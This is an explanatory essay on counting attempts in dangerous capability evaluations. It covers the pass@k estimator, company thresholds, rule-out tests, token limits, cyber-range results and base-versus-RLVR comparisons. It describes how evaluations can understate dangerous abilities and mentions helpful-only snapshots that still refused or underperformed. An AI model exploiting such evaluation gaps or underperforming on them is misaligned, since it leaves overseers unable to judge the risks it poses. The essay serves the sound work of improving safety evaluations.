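# Should dangerous capability evaluations score base models at pass@k?

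## What pass@k measures and what hazard evaluations decide

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and sometimes during training, and use the results to decide how strong the model's safeguards have to be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting these tests, describes them as a key part of the companies' safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

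A typical test gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. The count depends on which version of the model is tested and on how many attempts it gets, because its answers vary between attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The case for measuring it on the base model, the version that exists before a developer trains the model to follow instructions, starts from research on reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that on mathematics problems, base models overtake the versions trained with reinforcement learning once k is large.

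### How a developer makes a model, and why its attempts differ

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably carry out requests, and its answers are often badly formatted or nonsensical. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it further on examples of requests with good responses, and usually also trains it to refuse harmful requests.

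Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The checking program, called a verifier, returns 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. (In a hazard evaluation, "verifier" also covers any other way the evaluator or the attacker can tell that an attempt succeeded.) RLVR does not always follow instruction tuning. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues studied models that had gone straight from pretraining to RLVR, but for coding they started from instruction-tuned models. Some researchers call any model that RLVR starts from a "base model", so readers of these comparisons have to check whether that model was instruction-tuned.

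Attempts differ because, at each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. One different token early on can lead to a different solution. Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, also vary for other reasons. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points to ambiguous tasks and the agent's interactions with its environment.

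Ability on a task is therefore a probability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows this with three short programming problems. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved them in a single try with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Someone who ran each problem once would most likely have recorded one success and two failures, and could not have told the 17% problem from the 0.5% problem.

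In pass@k, an attempt is one independent run from the start. For example, *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses a protocol in which each attempt restarts the environment and the agent's history and receives no feedback from earlier attempts. The evaluator repeats a run if the testing equipment breaks down, but counts it as a failure if the agent makes a mistake, exhausts its budget or refuses.

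### Thresholds and rule-out evaluations

Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for a commercial product, but it can mislead in a hazard evaluation, where the score helps determine what safeguards a model needs. Most large developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High in the biological and chemical category if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would suffice.

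Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar table. For models that can significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background obtain and use such weapons, the company plans input and output filters, access controls for trusted users, and security measures. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy went further, committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

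In a hazard evaluation, a low score matters as much as a high one because it can serve as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A test used this way is a rule-out evaluation. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model stays below preset scores on the automated tests, an internal group of company leaders may conclude that it has not reached High or Critical and recommend no further action. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a more targeted version. Experts name an ability that an attacker would still need to cause severe harm, such as laboratory skill, and the developer tries to show that the model lacks it.

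The method's weakness is that failure is weaker evidence than success. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, or it may have refused, received a poor prompt, lacked a tool or needed another try. If a rule-out evaluation understates ability for any of these reasons, the safeguards stay off and nobody has reason to test again. An evaluation that overstates ability causes delay and some unnecessary precautions, so the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to test too many models further rather than too few.

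Evaluators try to avoid understating a model's abilities through elicitation, the effort they put into getting its best performance with prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. They often test a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions but does not refuse harmful requests. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in use. In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its evaluations up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as picking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of serious understatement to be low. The Frontier Model Forum would match the elicitation effort to what realistic attackers could achieve with their resources, since an ability that no one can elicit does no harm.

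Ruling out an ability is now a practical difficulty. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On that judgement alone, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, the first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (*Safety overview*, 2026). The levels may change, as Constantin reported in mid-August that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

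### From one attempt to k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged in the same way. For one task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Codex's 17% problem reaches 84% at ten attempts. The problem with a success rate of one in two hundred reaches 39% at a hundred.

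In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator could run the model k times and note whether anything worked, but that answer is very noisy. Chen and colleagues, who took the metric from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues, supplied the estimator that is now standard. Run the model n times, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no success.

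Suppose a model succeeds once in 16 runs and the evaluator wants pass@12. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 runs from 16, and 455 of them, or a quarter, exclude the one success, so the estimate is 75%. With two successes in 16 runs, only 91 of the 1,820 choices exclude both, so one more success raises the estimate by 20 percentage points, to 95%.

The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. The number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the fraction is a sum over the possible values of c, each weighted by its binomial probability. The counting factors in each term reduce to C(n − k, c), and (1 − p)^k factors out of the sum. The remaining terms are the probabilities of each possible number of successes in n − k runs, which add up to 1, so the expected fraction is (1 − p)^k.

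Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate straight into the first formula underestimates pass@k on average. With one success in 16 runs, for example, this method gives 54%, while the estimator gives 75%. They also showed that the gap does not fully close even when the number of runs is more than five times k. In a rule-out evaluation, an underestimate is dangerous because it can lead evaluators to rule out a capability the model has.

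Temperature can have the same effect. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because many attempts are more likely to include a correct one when they vary more. An evaluator who runs many attempts with the settings that work best for one will tend to understate pass@k.

Large values of k can also overstate ability. Yue and colleagues note that a model may get the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, so they check samples of the reasoning by hand. They add that even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution if k were astronomically large. On a multiple-choice test, a much smaller k is enough for guessing to succeed. With four options per question, blind guessing scores 94% at pass@10. Pass@k is evidence of ability only if the task is hard to pass by luck and someone could realistically make k attempts.

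### Equal pass@1, unequal hazard

Two models can both score 10% at pass@1 for different reasons. One might succeed on a tenth of its attempts at every task, while the other always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. With 20 attempts per task, the first model's score rises to 88%, while the second's stays at 10% no matter how many attempts it gets. A patient attacker can therefore get almost anything from the first model, whereas anyone can get a few things from the second on the first try but nothing more by retrying. A pass@1 score doesn't show which model is worse, because that depends on whether the attacker can retry and which tasks the second model can solve.

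A benchmark's average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass@k, which also depends on how success rates vary across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, an average of 35%. Putting 35% into the formula gives 88% for five attempts, but calculating the two groups separately gives the correct figure, 75%.

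Real results show the same clustering. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max made three attempts at each of roughly 3,000 tasks with scientific software, and about 16% of the attempts succeeded. If every task had been equally hard, the model would have solved about 40% of them at least once. It actually solved 27.9%, and it solved none in 20 of the 46 software families. Three attempts are too few to show whether the model can't solve the tasks in those families or would solve them only rarely, which is the distinction that matters for a hazard evaluation.

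### Measures that resemble pass@k

Several other scores also use repeated attempts, and they can differ enormously on the same task. The table shows them for a task where each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the model gets 20 attempts.

| Measure | The task counts as solved if | Value |
|---|---|---|
| pass@20 | at least one attempt succeeds | 88% |
| Best-of-20 | the one attempt that a selector picks is a success | 10% with a random pick, 88% with a perfect selector |
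| Majority vote | the most common answer is correct | near 0 if the wrong attempts agree with each other |
| pass^20 | all 20 attempts succeed | practically 0 |

Best-of-n measures how often a user gets a correct result when they must choose one of n attempts without knowing which are right. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them in one try. With 100 tries, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them, but when the researchers picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated tries therefore depended on having tests to identify a correct program. Yue and colleagues prefer pass@k to best-of-n and majority vote because they want to find the limits of what a model can produce, and they say they do not use pass@k to assess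 practical utility.

Pass^k, the score for success on all k attempts, measures reliability and can reverse the ranking that pass@k gives. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, a Gemini model and an Opus model each made eight attempts at 25 tasks. Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, while Opus solved 17 at least once and six on all eight. A bank would choose Opus for its reliability, but someone who needs a single success and can discard the failures would do slightly better with Gemini.

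Safety researchers also use pass^k. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents cross safety boundaries while carrying out ordinary requests. It scores the share of tasks on which all five attempts are free of violations, because even one violation can do great damage. The remaining tasks have at least one violation in five attempts, so their share is pass@5 with a violation counted as a success.

### Two choices in one question

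The question of whether hazard evaluations should score base models at pass@k combines two independent choices, which version of the model to score and how many attempts to allow. In their checklist for reports, McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact model version and the number of runs under separate headings.

The number of attempts depends on the attacker's situation. A campaign is all the attempts one attacker makes at one goal. The sampling budget is the number of attempts a score assumes, or the money or compute for them. A large budget is easy to justify for a resettable target, one that can be attacked again from the same starting state, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own machine. It is harder to justify where the first failure alerts a defender. Interaction depth, the number of steps an agent may take within one attempt, is a separate setting, and doubling it does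 not add a second attempt.

Which version to test depends on what attackers can obtain and which version shows the ability most clearly. The Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to assess a model identical or very close to the deployed one, and warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. An evaluator who agrees can still give the release candidate a hundred attempts at every task. If a company intends to publish the base model's weights, its evaluators have a reason to test that model at any value of k. Scoring the base model at pass@1 is a poor choice for a rule-out evaluation. A base model's advantage appears only at large k, so the result would probably understate the finished model's ability.

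## How current hazard evaluations count attempts

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic planned to give a model ten tries at each task and record a pass if any of them worked. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, quotes the company's reasoning that a model that passes a task 10% of the time could probably reach a much higher rate without much work.

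On that reasoning, it doesn't matter whether an attacker would ever try ten times, because one success in ten is a sign that the model could gain the ability with some further work. That is an empirical claim, and it may hold for some tasks and not others. Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, which tracks the companies' safety practices, agrees with the rule but gives another reason for it. Users often get many attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. The two reasons call for different values of k. Accounting for further training requires a k large enough to detect a success rate that training could raise, while for retrying, k should match the number of tries that a real attacker could make and check.

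Ten attempts also can't reliably separate models that succeed at least 10% of the time from those that don't. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts on average would fail Anthropic's test about a third of the time, and one that succeeds on 5% would pass it about 40% of the time.

Later reports used different numbers of attempts. OpenAI reported pass@12, estimated from 16 runs. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts, and the UK and US government institutes gave OpenAI's o1 model ten. The choice of k alone can change a score a lot, as these values for a single task show.

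| Success rate of one attempt | pass@10 | pass@12 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 46% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 72% | 96% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 12 changes scores little, but increasing it to 30 nearly doubles the score of a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts. Rule-out evaluations are most likely to go wrong at such low success rates.

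### One attempt at AI research tasks

Developers often allowed a model only one attempt when testing whether it could do AI research. Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for this in 2025 and used Google DeepMind's results to show how much the number of attempts can matter. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test. It later recalculated the score for the same model with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72.

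Other settings can affect scores just as much. On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, outside researchers raised a model's score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a version of Claude, while METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had measured 0.51. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that evaluations can greatly understate a model's capabilities, but not how often they do.

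Research tasks can reasonably be scored on single attempts, because a company deciding whether a model could replace its researchers cares about the quality of its ordinary work. If one research report in ten is sound, somebody still has to read all ten and recognise the good one. The case is weaker where a program can score the result, for instance by timing how fast a small model trains, because picking the best attempt then takes almost no effort. METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic printed in its September 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), suggest that both kinds of work matter. The model was especially strong on tasks with clear numerical measures of success and plenty of feedback, but still below expert level on tasks that needed more judgement. METR tentatively thinks that much real AI research offers sparser and more expensive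 feedback than the tests do. A pass@k score on tasks with clear numerical measures would therefore be a poor guide to performance on tasks that need more judgement.

### Anthropic's tests in September 2026

The same system card covers Fable 5.1, which has safeguards and went to the general public, and Mythos 5.1, which is the same model without safeguards and so shows the underlying ability. Anthropic says it usually evaluates several snapshots, or saved versions, during training. It then decides the risk level from the abilities of the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

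For biology and chemistry, Anthropic tested the final version of Mythos 5.1 and an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which it used where refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores, including in exercises with human experts. None of these results comes from a base model. The helpful-only snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that some of the model's scientific weaknesses were worse in it than in the final version. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment.

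Two of the biology tests have explicit attempt counts and limits on time and tokens. Anthropic ran the first with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. It made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The human comparison group, 57 people from the leading edge of machine learning for biology, had two to three hours. In the second test, the model predicts whether modified virus shells will assemble correctly. It made eight attempts under each set of conditions, with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens.

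Anthropic compares the model's average over the eight attempts with its benchmarks, rather than scoring the best attempt as pass@8 would. The extra attempts therefore make the estimate more precise without giving the model more chances to pass. In the RNA evaluation, the lower benchmark is beating the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the higher one is beating the best of them. On prediction, Mythos 5.1's average passed only the lower benchmark. One of its eight attempts beat the best human, so the model would have passed both benchmarks if Anthropic had scored its best attempt.

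Whether to score the best attempt depends on whether a user could recognise it. The graders had measurements for the test sequences. A user without those measurements could check predictions against known data, but could not be sure which of eight attempts would do best on new sequences. Averaging is also the natural way to compare a model with people who each took the test once.

Anthropic also ran a version of the RNA test that is closer to how a long project works. It gave Mythos 5.1 eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, with their scores, and told it to improve on them, allowing it 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with these reports than without them. Pass@k leaves out this kind of gain because it assumes each attempt starts afresh. If an attacker learns from failures, pass@k may understate what a series of attempts can achieve,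 even when k is large.

A single success did count in another test, which examines whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past gene synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic credited Mythos 5.1 with one of ten pathogens, for which the model had met all five grading criteria exactly once. That was well short of the company's lower level of concern, which requires success on all ten. Anthropic doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to drop the test. Raising k would not fix this, because it gives a faulty verifier more chances to pass a bad design.

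Anthropic has stopped running its automated AI research tasks because recent models beat the highest human scores on many of them. It now judges this ability mainly by its staff's experience of working with the model, so the choice between pass@1 and pass@k has little effect on the judgement. It also uses an internal test in which the model diagnoses engineering problems that the staff once solved, and expects a model that could replace its researchers to score at least 85%.

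Outside testers may see yet another version of a model. METR (2026) summarised its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but its observations of an early snapshot dated from 23 September. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based this largely on one task, a competition to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

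The security company Irregular also reports plain averages in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its account of testing OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 94% and 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. More attempts could hardly raise the network attack scores. They might raise the scores for avoiding detection considerably or not at all, because an average does not show how success rates vary across tasks. An attacker also may not get a second try at avoiding detection.

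### The time horizon as a single-attempt measure

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, uses single-attempt success rates. *Time horizon* here means the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, which applies the method to hacking tasks, sets out the steps. The evaluator labels each task with the time an expert would take, runs the model on all of them, fits a curve of success against task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A curve of this kind has the form

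P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

A model with a five-hour horizon may therefore still succeed at longer tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks. It needs a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt to have an even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. On the fitted curve, the rate does not fall that low until tasks take a human more than 100 hours. This is an upper limit on what retrying could add, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

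The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, uses a stricter version for its hacking tasks, with an 80% success rate instead of 50%. A high bar suits measuring what a model can do reliably without supervision. But it can mislead in a rule-out evaluation, because an attacker with a copy of the target and time to spare may accept a much lower success rate.

### Token limits on each attempt

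A time horizon also depends on how long each attempt may run. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limited attempts at these hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens, and acknowledged that this understates what the models can do. The institute chose the limit to keep results comparable over time. Without it, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon. This is a sound reason for a low limit when tracking a trend, but not when trying to rule out an ability.

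The institute had already measured how much capability evaluations miss because of such limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with Irregular on models released up to November 2025. AISI let each attempt run to 50 million tokens, with a tool that condensed the history so that the model could keep track of it. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Across the tasks, each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

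In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the analysis to other kinds of work and expressed the effect as time horizons. For the best current models, the 80% horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so the lower limit had understated both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

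An evaluator can't always make up for a low token limit by allowing more attempts. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July, AISI had seen no model complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Twelve attempts of 2.5 million tokens each use the same total, but on this evidence all twelve would run out before the end, so pass@12 would be zero even for a model that might finish in a single attempt with all 30 million. AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

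More tokens do not help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token limit. The institute thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. In March, AISI noted results from METR suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks. It also cautioned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

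Cost need not prevent evaluators from running many attempts at a task. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Thirty average runs at one task would cost about $300, though a large test has many tasks. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run, a 5% success rate means $200 per success. As the token limit rises, this figure first falls because more attempts succeed, then climbs because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The token limit at which the figure is lowest suggests when to start again rather than continue.

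AISI now tests models at several token limits and reports how the results change. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether more tokens still let a model complete harder tasks. A low score is better evidence of inability if it has stopped rising with more tokens. But raising the token limit doesn't show how much a fresh attempt would add, so an evaluation meant to rule out a capability needs to vary both the limit and the number of attempts.

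### When every attempt succeeds

AISI's hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and work through without human help. Earlier in 2026, models' results on these ranges depended heavily on the number of attempts. In May, AISI reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in three of ten. Their pass@1 scores are 60% and 30%, but the standard estimator gives pass@3 scores of 97% and 71%, which separate the two models less clearly. The Mythos version was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts, so a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing.

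By December, two models had solved a harder range, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

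For the two Astra models, the choice of k hardly matters. When p is close to 1, a single attempt almost always succeeds, so pass@1 and pass@30 are almost the same. Twelve straight successes do not prove that p is 1, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would produce such a run about one time in twenty. But even that model would succeed at least once in two attempts 95% of the time. An attacker would therefore not need many samples, and an evaluator could detect the ability without pass@k.

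The models still differ in how much time and money a success takes. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A pass rate at any k would not show that improvement.

GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, so its estimated pass@k is zero for every k up to the number of runs, whether it can't do the task or would succeed one time in fifty. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI also described the results in general as a lower bound.

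Other features of the test limit what can be inferred about real attacks from the success rates. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. No security team was watching the range, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as Thesis9 reports. A higher k would not correct for any of these, because each changes the success rate of a single attempt.

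### What thresholds say about budgets

Most capability thresholds describe an outcome without specifying how many attempts a model gets, which makes test settings harder to choose. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical cyber ability if it can find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Neither description specifies a number of attempts, a success rate or a cost, so a model could meet the second one even if it succeeded only once in a thousand expensive runs.

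Anthropic's thresholds include more detail about who would use the model. For known biological and chemical weapons, the user is a person or group with a basic technical background. For new ones, it is a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The second user could make far more attempts than the first and would be better at recognising a good result, but Anthropic does not specify a number of attempts for either.

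Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a cost limit. One way a model can cross it is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. In principle, an evaluator may therefore allow only as many attempts as that budget covers, including the time spent checking them. But the limit applies to ordinary research, and a biological or cyber attacker may be willing to pay much more than five times the usual price for a single success.

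Several policies set standards for elicitation instead. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve through means such as computing power at the time of use, tools and fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy told evaluators to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning and expert prompting. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific about attackers and aims to equip the model with tools and other aids like those that later users would add. Microsoft's 2025 framework says that the resources for elicitation should reflect those available to the actors in each threat scenario.

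If k should match attackers' resources, a fixed k for every test is hard to defend, because attackers can make far more attempts on a resettable target than on a closely watched one. But an instruction to match those resources determines k only if the developer has said which attackers it means, what they can spend, and how much risk from them it will accept. Developers have been vague about how much risk they will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

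## Base models against trained models on single-answer tasks

After choosing k, a developer must choose which version of the model to test. The main reason to choose the base model is the claim that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. If that is right, the base model's score at a large k is an upper bound on what RLVR can bring out, and hundreds of failed attempts by the base model are evidence that its trained successor lacks the ability too. Yue and colleagues argued for this claim in 2025, and other researchers have since disputed it, mostly with experiments on mathematics problems that have one checkable answer.

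### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR. The training algorithm was GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the average for that question. Yue and colleagues also included two trained models with strong results on AIME, an American competition for school students. The six benchmarks ranged from primary-school word problems to olympiad questions.

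Each model answered each question 128 or 1,024 times, at temperature 0.6 and with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Top-p sampling excluded the least likely tokens at each step. The set-up did not favour the base models, because their prompts left out the worked examples that usually help them give well-formed answers.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. The two AIME specialists started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still fell behind. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level questions in mathematics and science, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points, or roughly 24 questions, at k = 128.

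The same pattern appeared in coding and in mathematics with images, where the starting models were not raw base models. One of the coding models, for example, had already been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. These results show that RLVR can narrow the range of problems an instruction-tuned model solves, but not that a raw base model would beat a finished one.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, tested it on 821 others, and found that longer training widened the gap.

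| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, the difference was 41 to 45 points on the Omni-MATH test problems and 21 to 23 points on MATH500, an easier set. They treat this difference as room for better algorithms, which might turn success in 256 tries into success in one. An evaluator might treat it as the amount that a pass@1 test of the trained model misses, and nearly all of it comes from the number of attempts. At step 150, the trained model's score rises from 25.1% with one attempt to 68.3% with 256. Switching to the base model at 256 attempts adds another 0.8 points at step 150 and 5.2 points at step 450.

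### Whether the base model already has the solutions

A base model can outscore its trained version and still miss problems that the trained version solves, so Yue and colleagues compared the lists of solved problems. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. That one problem is enough to show that the starting model's results were not a strict upper bound on the trained version's, although the starting model might have solved it in another batch of samples.

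To find out whether the trained model's reasoning was new, they measured how surprising it was to the base model. The measure, perplexity, is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | the question and earlier tokens)),

where T is the length of the response, so a low value means that the model finds each token likely. They took two AIME problems and 16 responses to each from both models. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities as low as those of the base model's own most typical responses. The researchers conclude that the base model could have written them.

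This is good evidence that the trained model's steps were familiar, but weaker evidence about rare successes. It covers only two problems, and a per-token average does not show how improbable a whole response is. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10^−79. That is the probability of one exact response, and many different responses can be correct, so perplexity does not give the number of attempts needed for a success.

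By contrast, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on solutions written by that stronger model, beat its base model at every k in the experiment. A base model's score is therefore not an upper bound for a successor that has learned from a stronger model, even if it is one for a successor trained with RLVR.

Even for RLVR, the base model was not always ahead at k = 256. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six RLVR algorithms scored slightly higher (up to 69.7%, against 69.1%), and on MATH500 all six did. These differences amount to a few problems, too few to show that RLVR expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but they are evidence that the base model does not reliably lead by k = 256.

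*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that RLVR mainly brings out existing ability. The researchers chose 29 primary-school problems that a small base model got wrong when it always took the most likely token, but got right after training. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. The researchers attribute most of the gain from short training to better formatting, and find a modest gain in reasoning from longer training. Nearly a quarter of the base model's individual samples were already correct, so the result is weak evidence about problems at the edge of its ability.

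### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

A mathematics verifier usually checks only the final answer, so some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked the models' reasoning by hand and found little difference between the base and trained models. On the hardest primary-school problems that the models solved, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest that remained, the base model had sound reasoning for five of the six clear cases, and the trained model for four of six.

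Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the AIME-specialist models in the earlier study. An 8B model from DeepSeek judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

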